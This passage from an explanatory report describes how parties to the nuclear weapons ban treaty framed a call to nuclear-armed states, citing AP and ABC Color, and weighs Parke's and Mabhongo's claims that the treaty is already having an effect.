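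The way the parties made the call also kept it from looking like approval of nuclear weapons. The treaty forbids them to encourage anyone to possess such weapons, so praise for a well-run arsenal would have been awkward at the least. They addressed the call to the nuclear-armed states as a demand and combined it with much larger demands. The Associated Press reports that they called an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons "imperative", and ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026) adds that they agreed to stigmatise possession by any state and challenge the "fallacy" of deterrence. The press accounts record no objection to the call from ICAN, although Parke had rejected responsible management of nuclear weapons on the opening day.

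None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. Mabhongo said the parties would keep talking to them and that the treaty's norms were already having an effect. As examples, Parke cited a British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law for test victims. These changes concern how two governments treat people harmed by their weapons, and are not yet evidence that the treaty has affected how any government runs its command system.
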